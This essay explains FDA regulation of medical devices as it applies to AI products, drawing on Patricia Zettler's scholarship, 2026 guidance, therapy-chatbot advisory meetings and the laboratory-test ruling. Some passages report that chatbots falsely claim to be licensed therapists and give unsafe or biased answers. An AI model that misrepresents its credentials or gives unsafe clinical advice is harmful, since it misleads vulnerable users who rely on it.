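# Patricia Zettler on FDA Regulation of Digital Health and AI Products

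## Zettler's career and how the FDA reviews medical devices

Patricia J. Zettler is an American law professor who studies the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates drugs, medical devices, tobacco products and most food. Much of her writing is about which products the agency may regulate and how far courts and state governments can limit its power.

In US law, a medical device is a product that is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or function, and that does not work mainly by chemical action. Software can meet that definition. A program that looks for tumours in a scan is a device in the same legal sense as a pacemaker, whether it runs on hand-written rules or on a neural network. Zettler's arguments about the FDA's power over devices therefore apply to many products built on artificial intelligence (AI), although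 she had other products in mind.

### From the FDA to Ohio State

Zettler earned a psychology degree from Stanford University in 2002 and a law degree there in 2009, according to Ohio State University's *Patricia Zettler*, an older staff profile. She then worked until 2013 in the FDA's Office of the Chief Counsel, where she was an associate chief counsel, and later held academic posts at Stanford Law School and Georgia State University. She now holds the John W. Bricker chair at Ohio State's Moritz College of Law. From November 2023 to January 2025, she took leave to serve as deputy general counsel of the US Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, where she was responsible for FDA matters. According to her faculty page, Moritz College of Law's *Patricia J. Zettler, B.A., J.D.*, her work there included implementing FDA regulations and working with the Justice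 Department on lawsuits involving the agency.

She has twice worked as a government lawyer on FDA matters, and she tends to read the agency's powers broadly. In *What Lies Ahead for FDA Regulation of tDCS Products?* (2016), an article on consumer devices that pass a weak electric current through the brain, she writes of her "optimism about FDA's authority".

Zettler has written more than 60 articles in law reviews and medical journals, and she co-wrote the fifth edition of *Food and Drug Law* (2022), a casebook for law students. Much of her work covers nicotine and tobacco, opioids, stem cell treatments, the abortion drug mifepristone, and how very ill patients get experimental drugs outside clinical trials.

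No title on Zettler's publication list at Moritz College of Law, which runs from 2004 to 2026, is about AI. The 2026 press items on the same page concern peptides, an antidepressant warning, rare diseases and personalised gene editing. One 2026 article deals with social media, addiction and young people's mental health, which is a digital subject but does not involve a medical device. A general work on device law may well discuss software without mentioning it in the title. Still, Zettler's view of a given AI product mostly has to be inferred from her writing on other subjects.

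Several of her works support such inferences. With Erika Lietzan, a co-author of the casebook, she wrote the chapter on American device regulation in Hervey and Orentlicher's *The Oxford Handbook of Comparative Health Law*. The brain-stimulation article is about when a wellness product becomes a device, and her 2018 working paper, *Non-Therapeutic Uses and the FDA*, is about how the agency weighs benefits for people who are not ill. She has also written about the genetic testing company 23andMe, the division of power between the FDA and the states, and the agency's role in innovation. *Evaluating the Case Against FDA Independence* (2026), written with Rachel Sachs, covers the agency's place in government. Software is a minor topic in these works. A footnote in the 2016 article mentions mobile health technologies as an earlier case in which the FDA chose to apply only some of its requirements,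 and one in the working paper cites the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price on the quality of medical algorithms.

### Three classes and three routes to market

Congress set up the present system for regulating medical devices in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. It covers products ranging from tongue depressors to heart valves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*. The law sorts devices into three classes by risk. *Medical Device Approval and Regulation in the United States*, a guide from the law firm Hughes Hubbard, lists bandages and dental floss in Class I; catheters, syringes and hearing aids in Class II; and pacemakers in Class III.

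Devices in all three classes are subject to what the FDA calls general controls. The maker registers with the agency, lists the product, reports injuries and malfunctions, and runs a quality system for design and manufacture. Many Class I devices need nothing more before sale. Class II devices can also be subject to special controls, which are requirements for one type of device, such as a particular performance test or a warning on the label. Most of the argument about devices concerns premarket review, the FDA's assessment of a product before anyone may sell it, in which the review route matters as much as the class.

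Premarket approval (PMA) is the strictest route and the usual one for Class III devices. The manufacturer must use evidence about the device itself to give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective, which in practice requires clinical evidence.

To get clearance under section 510(k) of the statute, a maker must show that its new device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already lawfully on the market that the maker picks for comparison. Both must have the same intended use, meaning the purpose that the seller objectively intends for the product. If their technology differs significantly, the maker must supply data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate, and the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness.

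A new device with no predicate to compare it with is automatically placed in Class III, even if its risks are low. Through De Novo review, its maker can ask the FDA to put it in Class I or II instead. The maker must show that general controls, with special controls where necessary, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The research guide of Case Western Reserve University describes the older form of the procedure, in which a maker first had to file an unsuccessful 510(k). Since 2012 makers have been able to skip that step. A successful request also creates a new device type, which later makers can use as a predicate.

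### An imaging program at the FDA

Suppose a company has trained a program on chest X-rays. The first version draws a box around spots that may be lung nodules, and a radiologist reading the same image interprets them. If the FDA has already cleared a program with that purpose, the company will probably file a 510(k). If the older program finds nodules with hand-written rules and the new one uses a neural network, the company would address that technological difference with test results showing how many known nodules the new program finds in a set of images and how many false alarms it raises. Most AI devices so far have taken this route, as Class II devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

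Now suppose the company retrains the network to use the same X-ray to estimate a patient's chance of heart failure within five years, and no device on the market has that purpose, so there is no predicate. If the device's risk is low or moderate, De Novo review is the natural route, and the FDA might require special controls such as testing on patients from several hospitals.

In a third version, the program reports "cancer" or "no cancer" and no radiologist looks at the image, so no second reader can catch a tumour the program misses. If the FDA concluded that special controls could not contain that risk, the program would stay in Class III and the company would need a PMA. A program with no human reader might still qualify for De Novo review if its task were low-risk and the controls were good. The network may be much the same in all three versions, but the review pathway depends mostly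 on the use for which the company chooses to sell it.

### What "safe and effective" means

Zettler explains that the FDA generally takes the phrase to mean that a product's benefits outweigh its health risks for the uses described in its labelling. It cannot mean harmless, because no device is free of risk. She gives the example of the cancer drug Avastin, which the FDA had approved for several cancers. In 2011 the agency withdrew approval only for metastatic breast cancer, having decided that the evidence did not support that use. Device decisions also apply to specific uses, so clearance for finding nodules would not allow the company to sell its program for predicting heart failure.

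The FDA also considers only the benefits and risks that bear on health. Zettler notes that the statutes do not let the agency weigh social or moral objections to a product, although she concedes that the line is not always clear. On that reading, the FDA cannot consider whether the X-ray program will put radiologists out of work, but it can consider whether they will trust the program too much, because that could harm patients.

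Deciding how much evidence is enough is harder, and the statute gives the FDA wide discretion over it. Zettler again takes her example from cancer medicine, where the FDA approves some drugs because they shrink tumours, without proof that they prolong life. Some researchers think this is far too lenient, while other commentators find the whole process too onerous. She does not extend the example to software, but it applies there too. A program that finds more nodules does not necessarily help more patients, because some nodules would never have caused harm.

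The 510(k) route fits the standard least well. Zettler acknowledges that many device makers show equivalence where drug makers would often run clinical trials, but says the underlying purpose is the same, to ensure that new products are safe and effective. That is a fair account of the purpose, but a 510(k) file proves less than that. The Supreme Court observed in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that the 510(k) process focuses on equivalence, not safety, and a chain of predicates can lead back to a device that was on sale before 1976 and never went through premarket review.

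Kim (2026), a postdoctoral fellow in law and computer science at Zettler's own law school, raises a more radical objection for AI. Kim calls substantial equivalence "fundamentally incompatible with the processes and characteristics of machine learning" and thinks medical AI should not be regulated as a device at all. Zettler has not taken that position in any work on her list. The objection seems too strong for the first X-ray program if the company freezes the network before review, because the FDA can compare its error rates with those of an older program regardless of how either one works. The objection is stronger once the program starts to change.

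Under all three routes, the FDA judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same in use. A company that retrains its nodule finder every few months may have to submit a new 510(k) for a significant change. In 2022 Congress eased this requirement by allowing predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), in which the maker describes the modifications it will make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, those modifications need no new submission, though the plan does not cover changes the maker did not foresee.

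### Rules, guidance and the choice not to enforce

Congress provided for change control plans by statute, but the detailed advice on what an AI company should put in one comes from guidance the FDA published in August 2025. The statute and the guidance have different legal force.

To make a binding regulation, the FDA has to publish a proposal, take public comments and issue a final rule, which then goes into Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. FDLI (2021), a set of training slides from the Food and Drug Law Institute, lists the main device regulations, including those on 510(k) notices, PMA applications and the classification of device types. Guidance, which is not binding, tells companies how the agency currently reads the law and what it would like to see in a submission. A company may take another approach that satisfies the statute and the regulations, but few do so lightly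 because the agency that wrote the guidance will also review the product.

*FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* traces FDA software policy to a 1987 draft that exempted several kinds of computer products from premarket notification. One kind was software that left an opportunity for "competent human intervention". Software that finds nodules might have qualified if a radiologist checked its results. The FDA repeated the policy in a second draft in 1989, and neither draft was a binding rule.

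Some FDA documents carry even less weight. Zettler notes in the 2016 article that a warning letter to a company is neither final agency action nor a statement of general policy, though she uses such letters as evidence of how the agency thinks. In August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. The agency said the paper was not even draft guidance and changed no policy, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

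Enforcement discretion is the FDA's choice not to enforce a requirement that applies to a product. Its main legal support is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), in which death row prisoners had asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally may not review such a refusal. Zettler cites the case to support the view that the FDA may enforce premarket review but usually does not have to. She also cites an exception, *Cook v. FDA* (2013), in which a federal appeals court found that clear statutory language left the agency no choice.

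As an example of the FDA using its discretion, Zettler cites a machine that exfoliates the face to soften skin. The agency seems to have decided that premarket review of it would serve no public health purpose. She thinks such restraint is reasonable because it saves scarce staff time and may forestall complaints that regulation stifles innovation. Holding back where the public would find FDA authority odd may also help the agency keep that authority for more important cases. But this approach depends on the agency's estimate of the risk, which may be poor for a new technology. Zettler herself says that uncertainty about the benefits and risks of brain stimulators makes it hard to determine the right level of regulation.

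The X-ray company's legal position depends on why it does not have to file a 510(k). If its software only stores and displays images, Congress has excluded that function from the definition of a device, and the FDA cannot reverse the exclusion by changing its policy. If the FDA exempts a type of Class II device from 510(k) review, as it has considered doing for several kinds of AI radiology software, the product is still a device and the general controls still apply, including the duty to report injuries. Under enforcement discretion, the legal requirement remains, but the FDA has said it does not currently intend to enforce it. A later FDA commissioner could withdraw that policy, and the company would then need clearance for a product that hospitals had been using for years.

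## Brain stimulators, wellness apps and chatbots: when a product is a medical device

The FDA can review a product, or decide not to, only if it has authority over that product. For an app or a gadget, that nearly always means meeting the legal definition of a device. Zettler has argued in two articles that this definition extends well beyond the treatment of illness.

Her 2016 article deals with transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), which passes a weak current through the brain from electrodes on the scalp. Companies sell tDCS products to sick people as a treatment and to healthy people who hope to think faster or sleep better. Anna Wexler, who studies the regulation of these products, had argued that existing US law could cover them if regulators enforced it, though she doubted that the FDA's authority extended to all of them. Zettler agreed with her main point but thought the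 FDA's position was stronger than Wexler did. Zettler's 2018 working paper, a draft of *The FDA's Power Over Non-Therapeutic Uses of Drugs and Devices* (2021), covers non-therapeutic products in general. The published article may differ from it in places.

### Products for people who are not ill

The half of the device definition that covers effects on "the structure or any function of the body" does not depend on illness, so a product can fall under device law even if its maker never mentions a disease.

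Zettler applies this to advertising for tDCS products. She considers phrases such as "make your synapses fire faster" and "charge your mind" to be claims about the body's functions. She points out that the FDA classed phrases like "supports sleep" the same way in a 2000 rule on dietary supplements, and she sees no principled reason to read them differently on a brain stimulator. Some people in the neurogaming industry had believed that this wording would keep a product outside the definition. Context can also turn a wellness phrase into a disease claim. "Increase your attention span" may imply a treatment for ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder), since trouble concentrating is one of its best-known signs.

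She cites a 1951 federal appeals court decision that treated phonograph records sold with the promise "Sleep Guaranteed" as devices, and a 1971 district court decision that did the same with Scientology's E-meters because of claims that they improved health and intelligence. The records are the closer precedent for software, since they could affect a listener only through what they played. Zettler later repeated in *tDCS Research in a World With FDA Regulation* that products sold for wellness or enhancement generally meet the definition of a device.

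The definition binds the FDA as well as companies. The FDA had claimed discretion to treat a line of barium contrast agents as drugs, but in *Genus Medical Technologies v. FDA* (2021), an appeals court held that products meeting the device definition "must be regulated as devices". Zettler and her co-authors called the decision "divisive" in the title of a medical journal commentary, excerpted in Guts and Growth's *Genus Medical Technologies v. FDA* (2022). The ruling prevents the FDA from choosing to regulate such products as drugs instead, but it does not oblige the agency to enforce every device requirement against every device.

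### How the FDA works out what a seller intends

Intended use depends on objective intent, so a seller cannot settle the question by denying that a product is meant for medical use. The FDA usually relies on public claims. In the 2018 draft, Zettler lists other evidence that the agency or the courts have used: a product's design, internal company statements, claims the company has since dropped, and the circumstances of sale.

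In 2000, for example, the FDA told the maker of a machine that contracts facial muscles with electric current that the machine was a device "even if no claims were made for its specific use". In 2001, a court decided that unlabelled nitrous oxide sold outside a rock concert was a drug, because the setting gave buyers the necessary information. In a 2013 case about an eyelash product, the company's old claims still counted because it had neither disavowed them nor materially changed the formula.

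Zettler takes the same approach to Super Specific Devices, a tDCS seller that Wexler had described as making no claims. The company's page of user reviews discussed "treatment", and its directions page linked to instructions for placing the electrodes to improve movement or reduce pain. Zettler thinks that, together, these facts suggest the company intended its product to affect the body or treat disease. She adds that a product's known effects can also be evidence of intent. Her example is Magic Power Coffee, which contained a chemical relative of Viagra's active ingredient. The FDA sent its distributor a warning letter in 2010. She concedes that the evidence for tDCS is probably weaker than the evidence for Viagra. The argument from effects is therefore weaker than the argument from claims, because an uncertain effect is poor evidence of what a seller intends.

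When Zettler wrote the 2018 draft, the FDA had postponed a disputed change to its rules on such evidence. It settled the matter in a final rule, FDA (2021). Under that rule, a device's design and the circumstances of its distribution still count as evidence of intended use, but a company's knowledge that clinicians use an authorised device in a new way does not alone show that the company intends that use.

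### Limits from the courts and Congress

Read literally, the definition could cover a wool sweater, Zettler's example of a product that almost nobody wants the FDA to regulate. In cases about wrinkle creams in 1969 and 1971, two appeals courts and a district court concluded that a claim about the body makes a product a drug or device only if the claim is "medical", "drug-type" or "therapeutic". The FDA has sometimes adopted a similar limit, declining to treat athletic exercise equipment and implantable chips for non-medical identification as devices.

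Zettler does not think this limit excludes many products from FDA regulation. One of the appeals courts held that a claim to tighten the skin was medical enough, other courts have not imposed the requirement, and the FDA regulates lip fillers as devices although they treat no illness. She had argued in 2016 that tDCS products might meet the requirement anyway, because their sellers promise effects like those of drugs some people take to concentrate.

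Congress made a clearer exception in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software is not a device if it is meant to maintain or encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA had already counted claims to "enhance learning capacity" as wellness claims. Zettler therefore concludes in the 2018 draft that a video game meant to improve mental acuity is probably no longer a device, even though its maker intends it to affect the brain.

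She also treats the exception as evidence about the rest of the definition. If only products with a narrowly medical purpose could be devices, Congress might not have needed to exclude wellness software. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators often write exceptions to remove doubt. The FDA already had a policy of not enforcing device requirements for many such products, and Congress may have wanted to make that policy permanent. Congress has also added products to the device category. In 2003 the FDA considered decorative contact lenses cosmetics if sellers made no claims about physical effects, but two years later Congress declared all contact lenses devices.

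### The 2026 policies on wellness and clinical software

The Cures Act exception does not cover hardware, but the FDA has a broader policy for general wellness products of all kinds. In *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued that January, the FDA says it does not intend to examine whether a low-risk product is a device if the product's only purpose is general wellness. It lists a neurostimulator sold to improve memory as an example of a product that is not low risk. A memory game is therefore probably outside device law, but a tDCS headset with the same slogan qualifies for neither the exception nor the policy. That fits Zettler's 2016 position, although the FDA does not say in the guidance that the headset is a device.

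A small change in an app maker's claims can determine whether the FDA's wellness policy covers the app. The maker may claim that tracking sleep and exercise, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help users live well with anxiety, but a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder takes the app outside the policy. The FDA states that software playing music to "soothe and relax" is not a device function, a position that differs considerably from the 1951 ruling on sleep records. It places an app that reminds people to stay out of strong sun to reduce their risk of skin cancer within the wellness policy, without saying that the app falls outside the definition of a device. If the sun app is a device, it is free from regulation only because of a policy that the FDA can withdraw.

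The biggest change in 2026 was for wearable sensors. The FDA had earlier sent a warning letter to WHOOP, whose wearable estimates blood pressure. The agency argued that such an estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, even if the company ties it to wellness. In a law blog post, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) conclude that the new guidance "guts" the letter. A wristband can now display blood pressure as a wellness product if the maker has validated the values and avoids medical claims.

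The FDA's "inherently associated" theory, which Gonzalez and Newberger think the agency invented, had a precedent of sorts in its 2000 letter about the facial machine. There, too, the FDA went beyond the claims and considered what the product did. In 2026, the agency gave more weight to sellers' claims and less to the wider evidence that Zettler describes.

On the same day, the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software, which helps clinicians make decisions about a patient's care. The Cures Act excludes this software from the device definition if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain test results and signals, it must work with medical information, and it must be intended to support a health professional's decisions. It must also explain the basis for its recommendations well enough that the professional does not rely mainly on them. A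 program that finds lung nodules does not qualify for the exclusion because it analyses images.

The FDA now exercises enforcement discretion for some software that fails the conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger explain that a program may, without FDA review, estimate a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. A program that predicts an event in the next 24 hours still needs review, and the FDA has not made clear where the line between those two cases falls.

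Lawyers have assessed the two January revisions differently. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the decision-support revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. Gonzalez and Newberger expect the wellness revision to let many more products reach the market without review, and they wonder whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety.

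The decision-support exclusion covers only software for health professionals, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that talks to patients. The FDA confirms in the summary of *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that its existing digital health policies apply to device software for patients and caregivers.

### Therapy chatbots at the FDA

By November 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices. None used generative AI for a mental health condition, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). In 2026 the agency cleared UpDoc's patient-facing language model. The clearance applies only to that model's intended use, so it does not settle how the FDA would judge a chatbot that offers therapy.

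At the November meeting, the FDA asked its outside advisers about a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depressive disorder who were not in therapy. The chatbot would imitate a human therapist in conversation. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that committee members saw benefits for patients in rural and under-resourced areas, but worried that the chatbot could give false answers, show bias or miss cues that a human therapist would notice. They wanted a clinician to evaluate each patient before prescribing it, and a plan in case symptoms got worse.

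The committee also doubted that people on a waiting list would make a good trial comparison group. Craven (2025), in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*, reports that the psychiatrist John Torous first wanted agreement on what to compare a chatbot with, which might be a chatbot conversation about something non-medical, a medicine or a walk. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the committee that his team's Therabot had strongly improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a randomised trial. Experts had written Therabot's training material by hand, after earlier versions trained on support forums and therapy transcripts gave unsafe or ineffective answers, so the trial is weak evidence about chatbots built in other ways.

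Members were more cautious about selling the imaginary chatbot over the counter, or letting it diagnose depression without a clinician. Ray Dorsey wanted years of safety data from thousands of people. When the questions turned to children, the chair, Ami Bhatt, said the discussion had left the committee "a little bit speechless". Jessica Jackson of Mental Health America said the over-the-counter version sounded to her more like a wellness app, and that the FDA would have to define therapy before it could regulate the product, Craven reports.

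### When the algorithm changes after sale

The maker of a therapy chatbot would probably want to update it often, and could ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the agency's guidance, the plan should describe the planned changes, explain how the maker will test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

For example, a company might plan to retrain, every three months, the part of its chatbot that detects suicidal messages. The protocol could specify a set of test conversations, a minimum share of crises that the new version must detect and a maximum rate of false alarms. If the new version passed, the company could release it and record the change; otherwise, the old version would stay in use. The company could not use the plan to have the chatbot start treating bipolar disorder, because the modifications should stay within the device's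 intended use.

A plan is less useful for changes the company did not choose. Accuracy can drift as users' language changes, and a company that rents its language model from a supplier may have little control over updates. At the 2025 meeting, Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen argued that the FDA should examine drift before it authorises a product. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research thought that evaluating constantly changing systems was nearly impossible, especially with the FDA's limited resources. According to the FDA summary, two speakers from MIT wanted companies to provide an interface that let outsiders test the models.

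Zettler has no known published view on adaptive algorithms. Her point that the FDA authorises a product for a particular use is consistent with the limit on change plans, but does not help decide how much a product's performance may vary within that use.

### One chatbot sold in three ways

The maker of a hypothetical chatbot could sell it to "sharpen learning", to "treat depression", or as a general assistant with a medical disclaimer. Zettler has not written about such a product, so the results come from applying her analysis and are not her own conclusions.

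"Sharpen learning" is a claim about brain function. On Zettler's reading, that claim would once have been enough to make the chatbot a device. The chatbot now probably falls under the Cures Act exception, like her mental-acuity game. The company could lose that protection by advertising to parents of children with ADHD, even if it never used the word "treat".

The same program is plainly a device if the company claims it can "treat depression". The FDA already has regulations for therapy software without AI that patients use alongside their usual care. A chatbot meant to replace a therapist would have a different intended use, so the company would probably need De Novo review or a PMA. Changing the slogan to "may help you live well with depression" might not avoid that review. The FDA allows that kind of wording for healthy habits with an accepted link to the disease, such as sleep or exercise,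 and a conversation that imitates therapy is not obviously one of them.

The general assistant is the hardest case. Some customers will ask it about their depression despite the disclaimer. This alone probably does not make it a device, because the seller's intention is what counts. But the disclaimer does not settle the matter either. If the company offered a "therapist" setting, published reviews from users who said the assistant had cured them, or discussed the market for depression treatment in internal messages, the FDA would have evidence much like what Zettler found on the Super Specific Devices website. Without such evidence, the case for FDA authority is weak.

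The advisory committee left broadly available AI tools off its agenda, but two academic speakers told it that people widely use general-purpose models for mental health support and that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. It is unclear whether a sentence a program generates counts as a claim by the program's seller. Zettler's examples give little guidance because they all involve statements or choices that people made.

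### The case for leaving wellness chatbots alone

Thomas Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, argued at the meeting against new rules for wellness chatbots. His company's app, Ash, supports users with stress and relationship problems. According to the FDA summary, Hull said that people are already turning to generative AI because of unmet need, that well-designed products can help them at low risk, and that existing FDA policy addresses the main dangers. Ash repeatedly tells its users that it cannot diagnose them and that they must pair it with professional care. Strict rules for such apps might push people towards general assistants with fewer safeguards.

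In 2016, Zettler described two ways to think about the risks of enhancement products, without choosing between them. A regulator might consider enhancement less valuable than treatment and accept only very low risks. Or it might decide that sick people need special protection and let healthy consumers take more risk. The second approach supports Hull's position if wellness chatbot users are healthy. Zuckerman told the committee that the categories overlap and that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association likewise described products that companies market for other purposes but people use as mental health tools.

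Their objection is much stronger for an app that invites people to talk about their distress than for a memory game. The FDA's wellness policy excludes invasive products, implants and other risky technologies, but its examples of risk are physical hazards such as laser burns and infection. The agency could decide that some chatbots are too risky for the policy. It could not use that reasoning for software under the Cures Act exception, because Congress did not limit the exception to low-risk software. To regulate a chatbot whose maker relied on that exception, the FDA would have to show that the chatbot's intended use was related to disease, and the maker's advertising might not be enough to prove it.

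## Laboratory tests and AI prescribing: limits set by courts and states

By long convention, the FDA regulates medical products, and the states regulate the practice of medicine, which is the care that clinicians give. Proof that a seller intends to treat disease therefore does not always give the FDA authority. A surgeon also intends to treat disease, but an operation is not a medical device. Similarly, a laboratory that runs a blood sample through an algorithm, or a company whose software writes prescriptions, can argue that it provides a medical service outside the FDA's authority.

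### Zettler's doubts about the line

Zettler thinks the convention is a poor guide to the law. In *Toward Coherent Federal Oversight of Medicine* (2015), she argued that the federal government already regulates medical practice extensively and lawfully. She pointed to a deadly 2012 outbreak of fungal meningitis linked to drug compounding (mixing medicines to order), which the states mostly regulated. She proposed that Congress and federal agencies should act when medical practice contributes to a national health problem that the states cannot address, and she used antibiotic resistance as her test case.

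She extended the argument with court cases in *Pharmaceutical Federalism* (2017). In 2014 Massachusetts prohibited clinicians from prescribing or dispensing Zohydro, an FDA-approved opioid, until its maker made it harder to abuse. Maine had exempted some foreign pharmacies from its licensing rules so that residents could import drugs. Both measures took the form of medical or pharmacy regulation, but federal judges looked at the states' aims and held that federal drug law preempted, or displaced, them.

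The stem cell case *United States v. Regenerative Sciences* is more relevant to new technology. Three Colorado physicians and their company took patients' bone marrow, isolated and processed the stem cells, and put them back into the same patients. They argued that this was the practice of medicine under Colorado law. A federal appeals court disagreed, partly because it considered the processed cells a product. It added that the FDA's authority could not depend on how each state defines medical practice.

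Zettler concludes that the FDA's jurisdiction depends on the words of its statutes. The agency may take actions that Congress has authorised even if they affect medical practice, and the Constitution does not forbid this. She does not claim that the FDA may regulate all of medicine. In a footnote, she cites Nicholson Price on the difficulty of applying the distinction to medical algorithms, but she does not pursue the point.

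### The case for keeping it

Defenders of the line can quote the Supreme Court, which in *Buckman* (2001) described the FDA's mission as regulating "without directly interfering with the practice of medicine". A lawyer who blogs as Bexis about drug and device litigation pairs that passage with an appeals court's view that the agency may inform the public but not give medical advice. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, similarly writes that physicians, not the FDA, set the standard of care.

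This makes practical sense because the FDA judges a product for a group of patients, while a doctor treats one person, who may have two diseases or may already have tried the usual drug. For that reason, doctors often prescribe approved products for unapproved uses, and a doctor who does so badly may face a licensing board or a malpractice suit. The FDA would need far more clinicians to supervise all those decisions.

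Congress has also written some protection for medical practice into device law. In 2021 a federal court relied on that protection to overturn an FDA ban on using electric shock devices to treat self-injury, because the agency had left the devices available for other uses. Congress changed the law in December 2022 to allow bans on particular uses. The Volokh contributor regards the change as the loss of a "pillar of physician autonomy". It fits Zettler's account fairly well, since Congress created the limit on the FDA and later narrowed it.

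But if the wording of the statute is decisive, as her own test holds, defenders have a strong argument that the definition of a device already excludes services, because a device must be a thing. A court accepted that argument in 2025.

### 23andMe and tests sold to consumers

The argument was of little use to 23andMe, which sold saliva kits directly to the public and told customers about their genetic risk of disease. In November 2013 the FDA warned the company that it was selling a device without authorisation. The agency worried, among other things, that a false result for a breast cancer gene could lead a woman to have unnecessary surgery. The company stopped offering health reports to new American customers but kept selling ancestry reports.

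Zettler, Jacob Sherkow and Henry Greely wrote a 2014 commentary on the dispute, *23andMe, the Food and Drug Administration, and the Future of Genetic Testing*. In her 2017 article, Zettler notes that tests giving only ancestry information or raw genetic data are generally thought not to be devices, and that the FDA's lenient policy for laboratories' own tests did not cover tests sold directly to consumers.

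In 2018 the FDA authorised a 23andMe report on three of the more than 1,000 known variants of the BRCA genes. A customer with none of the three could still have a high inherited risk of cancer. Zettler and Y. Tony Yang wrote about the agency's "regulatory shift" on such tests in a 2019 article. The FDA had become more willing to authorise them but still claimed the power to regulate them. It would probably claim the same power over an AI program that reads a customer's genetic file and reports a cancer risk, since no doctor or clinical laboratory would be providing the program as part of a service.

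### The laboratory test rule and its defeat

A laboratory-developed test (LDT) is a diagnostic test that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. The Congressional Research Service lists most newborn screening tests and genomic testing for cancer as examples. For decades the FDA held that these tests were devices but mostly chose not to enforce the device requirements. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services oversees the laboratories themselves under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) of 1988.

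In 2014, the FDA proposed to end its restraint in regulating laboratory-developed tests (LDTs). Laboratories objected that their tests were part of the practice of medicine. Zettler wrote in 2017 that a challenge based solely on that argument "seems unlikely to succeed", though she did not try to work out exactly when the FDA had authority over LDTs.

On 6 May 2024 the FDA issued a final rule that added ten words to its regulation on diagnostic products, so that they would count as devices "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". Enforcement would begin in stages over four years. The FDA estimated that the rule would initially affect about 79,000 tests at 1,181 laboratories and cost laboratories more than $1 billion a year. Zettler was then at the health department, but her faculty page does not mention this rule.

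Two trade and professional associations and several other plaintiffs sued, and on 31 March 2025 Judge Sean Jordan of a federal district court in Texas set the rule aside nationwide. Papagiannopoulos explains his reasoning in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a 2026 analysis of the case. The statute defines a device with words such as "instrument", "machine" and "implant", all of which Jordan read as names for physical objects. He considered a laboratory test to be something that trained people do with such objects, just as a radiologist uses a device to read an X-ray without the reading itself being a device. If using tools turned a service into a device, he reasoned, the FDA could regulate nearly every medical procedure.

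Jordan also relied on CLIA, the separate laboratory law that Congress passed in 1988. He saw little reason for Congress to pass it if the FDA had been able to regulate these tests since 1976. He also found it implausible that the whole laboratory sector had been "breaking the law for nearly fifty years", protected only by a policy that the FDA could withdraw.

The FDA's best answer was that the two laws address different problems. CLIA checks how well a laboratory performs a test, while device review checks whether the test works for its medical purpose. A laboratory can measure a gene accurately even if the gene has nothing to do with the disease. Jordan's comparison with the radiologist doesn't account for this problem, because the FDA has usually reviewed the X-ray machine but may never have reviewed the design of the laboratory's test. This is a strong argument for giving some regulator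 the power to review these tests, but a weaker argument that Congress gave that power to the FDA.

The government did not appeal, and the FDA rescinded the rule in September 2025. Papagiannopoulos thinks the court's reasoning effectively prevents another attempt without new legislation. That may overstate the decision's force as precedent, since one district judge's opinion does not bind other courts, but the same plaintiffs would very likely sue in Texas again over any new rule.

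Zettler's prediction looks worse after the ruling, though it was not exactly wrong. Jordan decided the case on the statute's words, as she recommends, and did not hold that state authority over medicine bars FDA regulation. But the deciding issue was the distinction between product and service, which she had thought might be "too unclear to be useful" for these tests. The stem cell ruling may be consistent with this result, because the Colorado physicians put a processed material into the patient's body, whereas a laboratory gives the doctor information.

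### An algorithm in the laboratory and one sold separately

Suppose a cancer laboratory trains a neural network to read a tumour's genetic sequence and estimate the chance that the cancer will return. The laboratory's staff run the program on samples from doctors and report a score. On Jordan's reasoning, the program is one of the tools they use to provide a service, and the FDA could not require premarket review of the test. CLIA would still apply, and a state might add its own requirements, as New York already does through its approval programme for laboratory tests. But for most such tests, no federal agency checks whether a high score predicts a relapse.

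The laboratory's position changes if it sells the program to hospitals. A hospital may use the program to provide a service, as it uses an X-ray machine, but the seller has still supplied a product. A company might argue that Jordan's reading excludes software because software is not a physical object, and some of his language, taken literally, supports that. But Congress excluded certain kinds of software from the device definition in 2016, which it would have had little reason to do if software could never be a device. Jordan argued similarly about the 1988 laboratory law.

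It is harder to classify a company that keeps the program on its own servers, receives data from hospitals and sends back reports. Jordan described a service that trained professionals develop and perform within a single laboratory. Papagiannopoulos points out that Jordan did not explain what would happen if more than one organisation developed the test. The company would have a fairly good claim to be providing a service if a pathologist checked and signed each report, but a much weaker one if the program worked alone, because Jordan's examples all involve a professional who exercises judgment. Papagiannopoulos expects that parties could use Jordan's reasoning in disputes over clinical decision software and telemedicine platforms.

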